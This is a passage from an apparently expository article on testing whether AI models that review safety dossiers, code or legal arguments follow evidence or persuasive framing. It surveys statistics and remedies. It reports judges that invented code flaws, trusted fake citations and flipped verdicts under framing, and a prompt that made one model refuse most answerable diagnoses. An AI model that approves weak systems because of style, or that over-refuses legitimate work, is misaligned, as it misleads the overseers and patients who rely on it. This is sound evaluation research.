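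A model could correctly reject a weak safety dossier by accident, so an experimenter should check whether it names the actual weakness. GPT-5.2 went against the usual pattern and flagged more code when the author was an expert. In nine cases, it correctly called the code vulnerable only with the expert's name attached, but its ten-word explanations identified the real flaw in only two and were partly right in two more. In one of the others, the program would crash if two items had the same name, but GPT-5.2 reported a memory problem that didn't exist.

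However, these models were already poor at the task. *Precision*, the share of flagged code that was really vulnerable, stayed between 49% and 55%, and a model that flagged code at random would have scored 50%. When *d*′ is near zero, recall and the false positive rate are nearly equal, so any shift in threshold moves them by nearly equal amounts. Discrimination was also so low that the context could hardly reduce it. The experiment therefore shows that context can shift the threshold a long way, but it can't establish that a reviewer who discriminates well would still do so in the same context.

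Not every shift is a mistake. The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error, so a model told about security breaches has some reason to flag more code. An author's record or an earlier scan can also be evidence. Shahriar and colleagues reply that closer inspection of harmless code would find nothing, so false positives should not rise. That is a good argument against closer inspection as the explanation. But a reviewer who can't settle the question from the code should use other relevant information, and doing so raises both the true and false positive rates. The invented flaws are better evidence of a mistake than the rise in false positives.

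In a deployment review, the hospital decides how to weigh a missed emergency against a delayed launch. A developer's remark about the downsides of delay should not change the model's threshold, though a similar instruction from the hospital could.

Compared with a neutral request to review the code, telling the models that clearing safe code avoids delays lowered recall by an average of 25 points, while telling them about breaches changed it by only 0.2 points. Comparing only the two framed prompts would not have shown which one caused the gap. Similarly, if the "plain" triage dossier is unusually dry or hesitant, part of the framing gap may be a penalty for dull prose. Adding a version in the developer's ordinary style would help to detect that.

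### Paired verdicts and flip rates

The model reviewed the same 100 systems in plain and persuasive language, so the experimenter can compare its decisions on the two versions of each weak dossier. The four numbers below are one possible set that gives approval rates of 30% and 55%.

| | Approved when persuasive | Rejected when persuasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Approved when plain** | 23 | 7 |
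| **Rejected when plain** | 32 | 38 |

Persuasive writing gained 32 approvals and lost 7, so the framing gap is 25 points. The flip rate is 39%, because 39 verdicts changed. If the experimenter counts only the 70 dossiers that the model rejected when they were written in plain language, the flip rate becomes 46%. This is the same kind of selection as in Tafveez's follow-up tests. All three figures are correct, but only the framing gap shows how many more weak systems the hospital would approve.

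With a noise floor of 24%, a second review of 100 plain dossiers might turn 12 rejections into approvals and 12 approvals into rejections, which leaves the approval rate unchanged. Noise of this kind always inflates a flip rate, but it makes a gap less precise without pushing it in either direction.

*McNemar's test* is the usual way to check whether a paired gap could be due to chance. It uses only the verdicts that changed, and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each change were equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 32 to 7 would then occur less than once in a thousand experiments. Comparing 30% with 55% as if they came from different dossiers would discard the pairing and usually make the test less likely to detect a real gap.

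### Shifts that cancel, and averages that can't

When Shahriar and colleagues changed the code's author from an expert to a novice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12 more pieces of vulnerable code but stopped flagging 15 others, a net change of three pieces out of 435. The team concluded that the author's identity had affected Claude in opposite directions, and that these effects almost canceled out.

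That may be right, and is a good reason to publish both counts. But a model whose verdicts occasionally change at random would produce the same pattern. The team repeated the experiment three times on 360 pieces of code and reported how much the overall gaps varied, which doesn't show how often individual verdicts change. Asking Claude twice about the same code with the same author would show whether 27 changes in 435 is unusual.

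Averaging over models can also hide effects. Claude's recall was 28 points higher after an explicit report that the code was vulnerable than after one that it was safe, while GPT-5.2's was 9 points lower. An average of these gaps would describe neither model, and a review panel of both might look steadier than either one even though both models would still be responding to the report.

One remedy is to drop the minus signs before averaging, as Shahriar and colleagues did for their overall measure of susceptibility. But random error then counts as an effect. On their smaller sample, the gaps had an average standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points between runs. If a model's true gap is zero and its measured gap varies that much, the measured gap will average about 2.7 points once its sign is dropped. Experimenters who report such averages should also report the result of the same calculation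 for two identical prompts.

### Gaps with the wrong cause

A significant test result shows that the edit changed the verdicts, but the cause may be something the experimenter never intended to vary. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with typos in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*. Four judges read 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina, and decided whether each response pointed to one of the two people or to neither. The team then added typos to about 30% of the words and had the judges decide again.

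| Judge | Changed from neither to one person | Changed from one person to neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

A study that gave Llama clean text from one group of writers and messy text from another would find about 6 percentage points more apparent bias in the messy group, even if both groups had expressed the same views. Collecting more responses would only make the false result look more certain. GPT-5.4's changes went almost equally in both directions, so the same typos would cause almost no gap.

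Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand the whole response to conclude that it favors nobody, but can pick a person from one surviving fragment. They did not test this explanation directly or have people confirm that every corrupted passage kept its meaning, although their rules never removed or reordered content words. The result also comes from a choice among three labels, so typos in a safety dossier might make a model either stricter or more lenient.

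Double rewriting usually removes the typos from both versions of a dossier, but other accidental differences can remain. A table that loses its columns in only one version, for example, could also change the verdict, so both versions should go through the same software.

### How many independent results are there?

The 3,822 responses in that experiment came from only 42 questions, each with 91 different pairs of names. If one question confuses a judge, the confusion can appear 91 times. Ryu and colleagues therefore also counted each question once, according to which kind of change was more common in its responses. With a mixture of typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation, Llama moved toward naming a person on 41 of the 42 questions and was tied on the other. For Qwen the count was 39 to 1, with two ties. These results clearly do not depend on a few odd questions. (The team notes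 that the same name pairs also recur across questions, which this test ignores.)

Deployment experiments invite the same mistake because it is cheap to ask a model again. Suppose an experimenter writes 20 pairs of dossiers and has the model review each pair ten times. There are 200 pairs of verdicts, but the results for one dossier resemble each other. If *k* is the number of dossiers, *m* the number of reviews of each and *r* the correlation between two framing effects measured on the same dossier, the effective sample size is

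*km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

With *r* = 0.5, the 200 pairs give about as much information as 36 independent pairs. Reviewing each dossier a hundred times instead of ten would raise that number to no more than 40, while writing 20 more dossiers and reviewing each ten times would double it from 36.

The simplest solution is to average the repeats, calculate one framing gap for each dossier, and run the test on those gaps. The same calculation works for the interaction if each system appears in all four versions. If all the dossiers are variations on one triage system, the test still supports conclusions only about triage dossiers of that type.

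### When is a gap close enough to zero?

Suppose a different model gains 10 approvals and loses 6 when 100 weak dossiers are rewritten to be persuasive. The framing gap is 4 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.45, so chance could easily explain it. But the test doesn't show that the gap is zero, and the 90% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 10.5 points. A gap of 10 points would be a serious fault, because the reviewer would be approving 10 more weak systems in every 100 because of their prose.

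An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the gap is large enough to matter. The experimenter decides in advance how large that is, for instance 5 points in either direction, and concludes that the gap is negligible only if the whole 90% interval falls inside that range. This model's interval does not, so it fails the test. If its true gap were zero and it still changed 16% of its verdicts, the experimenter would need about 550 dossiers to give it an 80% chance of passing.

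Claude's result with the expert and novice authors shows that a non-significant gap can also be informative. Verdicts changed in one direction for 12 pieces of code and in the other for 15, which gives a p-value of 0.70 on McNemar's test. With 435 pieces in total, the 90% interval for the gap is only about −2.7 to 1.3 points, if the pieces are independent. The net effect on recall is therefore small, although the author may still have affected individual verdicts.

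A study that reports indifference to evidence or resistance to framing needs both an oracle control and an equivalence test. An oracle control like Dycke and Gurevych's shows that the experiment could detect a clear reaction, and an equivalence test shows how small a reaction the experiment can rule out.

### Ceilings and floors

If a model approves 98% of strong, plainly written dossiers, persuasive writing can raise that rate by at most 2 points. A framing gap of 2 points for strong dossiers and 20 for weak ones might then reflect only this ceiling. Shahriar and colleagues found a similar difference when they told models to look for violations of coding guidelines. Recall rose by 4 points, from about 91%, for faults with a recognizable pattern, and by 11 points, from about 79%, for faults that require following the program's logic.

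Converting to log-odds corrects for some of this. If we treat those averages as if they came from one model, the instruction added about 0.7 to the log-odds for the easy faults and 0.9 for the hard ones. The ceiling therefore explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.

No correction is reliable when an approval rate is 0% or 100%. If a model approves all 50 strong dossiers, both its log-odds and *z*(*H*) are infinite. Analysts often add half an approval and half a rejection to the counts, which changes the rate from 100% to 99.0% and gives a *z* of 2.3. The same method gives 3.1 for 500 approvals out of 500, so the estimate of *d*′ depends partly on the number of dossiers tested.

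The experiment should preferably include dossiers of intermediate strength, so that some approval rates fall well away from 0% and 100%. This makes it easier to detect a framing effect and compare models. But these dossiers exaggerate how often framing would matter in a hospital that mostly receives clear cases, so the experimenter should weight the results by how common each kind of dossier is.

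### Decisions without an agreed answer

The formulas for discrimination assume that somebody knows which dossiers are strong. A numerical limit determines this for the triage system, but experts may disagree about a broader argument like DeepMind's safety case. Courts regularly face such disagreements, and *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

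Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument from each side, always by different advocates. Because the advocates were assigned to sides at random, a judge that ignored their arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* cases against each other, the judge's *persuadability* is

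|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

which runs from 0 to 0.5. In contests between the strongest and weakest advocates, the better one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge can get a low score either by being independent or by failing to tell good arguments from bad. They therefore ran two more tests. One reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The other gave the judge an argument only for the side it had rejected when shown only the facts.

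| Judge | Average persuadability | Verdicts that changed with the order (%) | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58 | 82 |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 38 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 0.10 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17 | 17 |

The four judges have almost the same persuadability, but GPT-5-nano and Magistral yielded to nearly any argument they heard on its own, and their verdicts often depended on the order. Claude and GPT-5.1 were much steadier. (Claude was less steady in another version of the one-sided test. When the prompt included its own earlier decision, it abandoned that decision 55% of the time.)

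The persuadability score also uses absolute values, so chance alone raises it. Each pair of advocates met about 100 times before each judge in each condition. With that many meetings, a judge that flipped a coin would score about 0.04 on average, which makes GPT-5-nano's 0.09 weaker evidence that it responded to the arguments at all.

A better advocate may raise better points, so persuadability is not the same as a framing gap. In all eight comparisons of an advocate model with and without a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, the model won more often with the summary, though usually by a small margin. Human opinion could not provide a firm standard of quality. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side, and chose the more persuasive argument in each. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance.

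An experimenter can measure both gaps on a contested safety dossier without knowing whether it deserves approval. The framing gap requires only two versions with the same evidence. The evidence gap can be measured if everyone agrees that one version has weaker support than the other, such as the same dossier with a valid test removed. The experimenter can't tell, however, whether the model's threshold is too low. If persuasive writing raises approvals of a disputed dossier from 40% to 60%, the writing has influenced the verdict, but the experimenter still doesn't know which rate, if either, is right.

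## What makes verdicts follow the evidence more closely?

A remedy for persuasive writing should shrink the framing gap without shrinking the evidence gap. A model that rejects every dossier has a framing gap of zero, but it is useless as a reviewer because its evidence gap is also zero.

The table applies this standard to the invented reviewer of 100 triage systems, with approval rates in percent and average gaps in percentage points.

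| Remedy | Strong, plain | Strong, persuasive | Weak, plain | Weak, persuasive | Framing gap | Evidence gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 90 | 30 | 55 | 17.5 | 42.5 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Much higher approval threshold | 12 | 24 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Successful remedy | 80 | 82 | 30 | 33 | 2.5 | 49.5 |

Raising the threshold leaves the model's assessments of the dossiers unchanged but makes approval much harder to get. The framing gap falls by 60% and the evidence gap by 62%, so framing still matters about as much relative to evidence. Stricter standards can be just as misleading with real prompts, since Li and colleagues' strict prompt lowered scores without consistently reducing sensitivity to framing.

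### Explicit decision rules

A hospital could give the model a rule to apply, so that the way the evidence is written has less influence on the verdict. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models nine cases about loans, emergency triage and grade appeals, with written rules that determined the right answer. In one case, the bank required a credit score of 680 and the applicant had 672, so the correct verdict was to refuse the loan. One version of the prompt added a vivid account of the applicant's hardship, and another added a passage of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. A third raised the applicant's score to 700, which should have changed the verdict.

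The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4). A direct order to approve raised approvals by 51 points, so the models were responding to more than just the rules.

The models also responded well to changed facts, but only where the rule was a simple threshold. In four of the loan and triage cases, they gave the right verdict on the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. In two grade appeals that depended on whether a student's documentation was good enough, they did so 44% and 55% of the time. The evidence gaps in those two cases were therefore at most about 44 and 55 points.

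Chun and Elkins also tested three cases with no clear answer. In the one that asked whether a student had made "substantial progress", emotional stories raised approvals by 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 17.9, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. In another test, they removed the rules against considering personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case. Approvals rose by 2.4 points. They count this as negligible because it is below their limit of 3, but the interval extends to 5.8, so the result fails an equivalence test.

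A hardship story is also easier to set aside than a persuasive dossier, because the dossier's persuasive words describe the evidence itself. For the triage system, the rule "approve only if the 95% upper bound is below 0.1%" sets a numerical threshold, but someone still has to judge whether the team would have noticed every miss and whether the test patients resemble the hospital's own. A confident tone could affect both judgments. The hospital can reduce the problem by turning these questions into requirements too, such as requiring that a doctor has checked every case the system marked as non-urgent.

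### Warnings and self-critique

Changing a few words in the prompt can make a large difference. Zhou and colleagues cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate for one addition from about 20% to 2% by changing the grading prompt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of prompting a judge to reduce bias. One warns the judge about a particular bias before it reads the answers. The other asks the judge to check its verdict for that bias and then decide again.

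The judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. Another model had added made-up citations, confident phrases or professional formatting to the incorrect answer and made the correct one plainer or more hesitant. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly.

| Judge | Citations: no remedy (%) | Citations: warning (%) | Citations: self-critique (%) | Formatting: no remedy (%) | Formatting: warning (%) | Formatting: self-critique (%) |
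| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

Confident phrases misled these judges much less than citations did, and Claude chose correctly 99% of the time even without a remedy. Warnings worked best against citations. Of Claude's 106 mistakes on questions with citations, it corrected 62 after a warning but only 28 through self-critique. During self-critique, it typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

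These results cover only half of what a deployment reviewer needs, because the surface cue was always on the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with citations would have scored 100%. A hospital that used such a judge as its reviewer would turn away careful developers who cite their sources. To rule out this strategy, an experimenter would have to put the cue on the correct answer in half of the pairs.

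In self-critique, Claude did about as well on most of the seven kinds of bias in the study when the prompt asked only about "any systematic bias" as when it named the right one. On the questions with fake citations, the general prompt raised accuracy by 2 points instead of almost 6, but a prompt that described all seven kinds produced the full gain.

Yun and colleagues tried similar remedies for spin in abstracts of cancer trials. Without a remedy, spin raised the models' average rating of a treatment's benefit by 3.38 points out of 10. Asking a model to decide whether the abstract contained spin, and then to rate the treatment in the same answer, reduced this to 1.14. Telling the model which abstracts contained spin reduced it only to 1.94. Asking the model to look for spin first helped less on a larger set of 150 abstracts, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin.

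In one published example, GPT-4o mini rated a treatment 7 with spin and 3 without. When prompted to look for spin, it gave ratings of 4 and 2. The prompt halved the framing gap but also lowered both ratings. None of the 30 cancer trials had found a significant benefit on its main outcome, so Yun and colleagues could not check whether the prompt would also lower the ratings of treatments that work.

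A remedy that helps one model may do little for another. Soumik combined a scoring guide, step-by-step analysis and a second comparison with the answers in reverse order. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant gain. (Reversing the order has no equivalent when a reviewer reads a single dossier.)

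### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

A prompt can direct a model's attention to missing evidence instead of warning it about style. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) gave four models medical questions, many with important information removed. An evidence-sufficiency prompt told the models to list the evidence present and the evidence missing, decide whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it was not.

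An answer counted as overconfident if it gave a definite diagnosis or plan without enough information to support it. Afrasyab also counted correct diagnoses in cases that did contain enough information, to check whether the prompt reduced accuracy there.

| Model | Overconfident, ordinary prompt (%) | Overconfident, special prompt (%) | Change in correct diagnoses (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
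| GPT-5.5 | 46.3 | 27.0 | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3 | 15.3 | −7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 5.7 | −10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7 | 50.7 | −58 |

With the special prompt, Gemini declined to diagnose 82% of the cases that had enough information, up from 18%. GPT-5.5 became more cautious with almost no loss of correct diagnoses. Across all the models, correct diagnoses fell 30 points, from 80.3% to 50.3%, but the four losses in the table average only 19 points, which suggests that Gemini accounted for a disproportionate share of the cases. The pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to what any one model would do.

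The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Overall, the rate of overconfident answers fell by 24.7 percentage points according to GPT-5.4-nano, which graded the answers, but by 13.1 according to Claude Sonnet 5. Two doctors reviewed a sample of answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe, and agreed with Sonnet on all 46 they could judge.

Headings such as "evidence missing" accounted for only part of the drop in overconfident answers. On a subset of the questions, adding the headings alone cut the rate from 46.7% to 37.7%, and adding the instruction to hold back cut it to 22.9%. When the same headings came with an instruction to commit to an answer, the rate rose to 79.8%. A hospital that uses this method should therefore also give its reviewer a way to hold back, such as a verdict that requests more testing. Afrasyab did not vary how persuasively the cases were written, so the study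 can't show whether the prompt reduces the framing gap.

### Steadier verdicts can still be wrong

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to choose between two options in medical, legal and moral scenarios. They then reworded the scenarios or options to appeal to particular values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or describe an option more vividly. Depending on the model, 22% to 32% of the choices changed.

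Ordinary paraphrases also changed many choices, so these flip rates overstate the effect of framing. Wording that appealed to values changed 36% to 47% of choices, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases. Vivid wording changed no more choices than paraphrases did. Some of the wording that appealed to values also seems to change the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate".

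Telling the models to be objective raised the flip rates to between 51% and 53%. With two options, a new choice unrelated to the old one would differ from it roughly half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general instead of making them more sensitive to framing.

Hwang and colleagues had more success with a method called VALIGN, which changes a model's internal activity while it reads. They first record the model's activity as it describes its own values, and how urgent or vivid wording tends to change that activity. VALIGN then strengthens the activity linked to values and removes that linked to urgency and vividness. They also prompt the model to rely on its core values. Flip rates fell from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen and from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral.

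VALIGN did not reliably make the choices more accurate. In scenarios about conflicting personal obligations, it lowered Mistral's accuracy by 18.8 points under one kind of framing and raised Qwen's by 16.5 points under another. In one set of triage scenarios, it raised accuracy slightly, but the models were still right only 46% to 54% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed or always chosen the first option, which would have been perfectly consistent.

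### Training on counterfactual pairs

Training can address both gaps at once if some examples reward a model for noticing a change in substance and others penalize it for reacting to anything else. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used this approach in a method called Crome. It trains reward models, which score answers while a chatbot is being trained, and it has four steps:

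1. A language model lists the qualities that should determine the score, such as factual accuracy and relevance to the question. These are the *causal rubrics*.
2. The language model rewrites an answer so that one of these qualities gets better or worse and as little else as possible changes. The reward model has to give the better version a higher score.
3. The researchers take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answers that question, so the reward model has to score them equally, however much they differ in length or layout.
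4. A reward model trained without these pairs tries to judge them, and the researchers keep the pairs that it gets wrong or finds uncertain.

Let Δ be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. The reward model's estimate of the probability that the first answer is better is σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is

−log σ(Δ) if the first answer should win, and

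−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] if the answers should tie.

When the two answers have equal scores, the penalty is 0.69, whether the first answer should win or the two should tie. If the first answer leads by 2 points, the penalty falls to 0.13 when it should win and rises to 1.13 when the answers should tie. The model therefore learns to give different scores to answers that differ in substance and to ignore other differences.

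A reward model built on Gemma-2-9B and trained with Crome chose the better answer 87.8% of the time on a standard test, compared with 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with an earlier method for making reward models robust. Crome therefore improved the model's response to substance, but the gain in resistance to style is less clear. When researchers altered the test material in ways that should not affect its meaning, accuracy fell by 19.8% with Crome and 21.5% with the earlier method. The model trained with Crome was still more accurate on the altered material, mostly because its accuracy was higher before the changes.

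A deployment reviewer could be trained on pairs with a clear winner, such as a dossier with 6,000 test cases and the same dossier with 300, and on pairs labeled as ties. A plain dossier and its persuasive rewrite are a tie only if the substance stays the same, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change it. If the rewrite turns "adult patients" into "patients" and the pair is still labeled a tie, the reviewer learns to ignore the difference. Attaching both dossiers to an unrelated question avoids this. For example, if both dossiers are about triage and the question is whether to approve a fraud detector, neither supports approval, so the reviewer should score them equally even if the rewrite dropped a caveat. Crome was trained on short chatbot replies, and nobody seems to have tried it on documents as long as a safety dossier.

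### Removing the style before judging

Another approach is to strip out the persuasive language before the reviewer sees it. Priest (2026) tested this in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, using complaints to US financial companies. Models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education levels and social classes. GPT-4o-mini then decided whether the customer should get nothing (0), some other remedy (1) or money (2). In a second run, it first rewrote every complaint in the same plain, polite style.

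Before this step, complaints in a college-educated style scored 0.031 higher on average than those in a high-school style. Afterwards the difference was 0.002, and the gap between high and low social class had fallen from 0.024 to 0.003. To check that facts still mattered, Priest compared complaints that described a documented bank error with versions that blamed the customer. The difference between these verdicts was still 99% as large as before the step.

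This remedy meets the standard on average, though the original gaps were tiny. It did not make individual decisions significantly more consistent, probably because each plain rewrite is a new wording that the model can react to. With Jev, a model that gives probabilities instead of written answers, the gaps for age and education reversed instead of disappearing. In 6.5% of the plain rewrites, at least one of two checking models found a change that could affect the decision. The test of whether facts still mattered used obvious differences, so it would not have detected the loss of a small caveat.

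A neutral style also can't help a reviewer that doesn't understand the content. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student solutions that an AI judge had seriously misgraded, putting them in a standard format. The judge still made a serious error on 88.9% of them.

### A proposal: extract first, then judge

A stronger version of this remedy would discard the prose. One model would copy the claims, tests, sample sizes and gaps into a neutral table, and another would reach a verdict from the table alone. None of the studies discussed here tested this approach on safety dossiers.

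The hospital should choose the rows before anyone opens the dossier. If the extracting model chose them, it might include only topics the developer wanted to discuss. Fixed rows also turn a missing test into an empty cell, which should be easier to notice than a missing paragraph. This matters because the models Fox and colleagues tested were poor at detecting omissions.

Existing prompts offer ways to fill in the table. The prompt in *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) has a model list a paper's claims and then find evidence for each, without using the abstract or introduction. A similar rule for dossiers would keep the developer's summary from being used as evidence for its own claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) has a model check each claim only against a word-for-word quotation from the source. In *Cherry-pick Override*, a model breaks a claim into parts and marks the evidence on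 each part as supporting, refuting, insufficient or mixed.

Suppose the weak triage dossier says: "Our trusted, safety-first system was tested on 400 adult emergencies without a single miss. A nurse rereads every non-urgent note." The table might look like this:

| Required information | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Emergencies tested | 400 |
| Emergencies missed | 0 |
| 95% upper bound on the miss rate | 0.75% (calculated by a program) |
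| Highest miss rate allowed | 0.1% |
| Patients tested | Adults |
| Separate results for children | Not reported |
| How the team would have noticed a miss | Not reported |
| Rereading of non-urgent notes | Claimed, with no supporting record |

The judge no longer sees "trusted" or "safety-first", and it can reject the system based on the upper bound alone. It shouldn't see the quotations either, because "without a single miss" sounds more impressive than 0 misses out of 400. A separate checker can compare each entry with its quotation before the table reaches the judge.

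The experimenter can also test the extraction separately by running it on a plain and a persuasive dossier with the same evidence. The two tables should match, and any difference shows where the framing or an extraction error affected the result. This check matters because Yun and colleagues found that spin in medical abstracts carried over into models' summaries. A column for the developer's conclusions would probably reintroduce spin into the table.

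Extraction can also lose evidence. If the dossier reports "one confirmed miss" and the table records only "1", the judge can't tell that there may have been a second. An unexpected danger, such as the system failing when the hospital's network is slow, may not fit any row. Someone should search the full dossier for safety information that the table leaves out, and add it before the judge reaches a verdict.

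The relationships between pieces of evidence are the hardest thing to put in a table. The eleven tests in DeepMind's safety case amounted to about three, so a table with eleven rows would make that evidence look stronger than it was. The extracting model would have to group the tests by what they could reveal, which requires much of the judgment that the table was supposed to leave to the reviewer.
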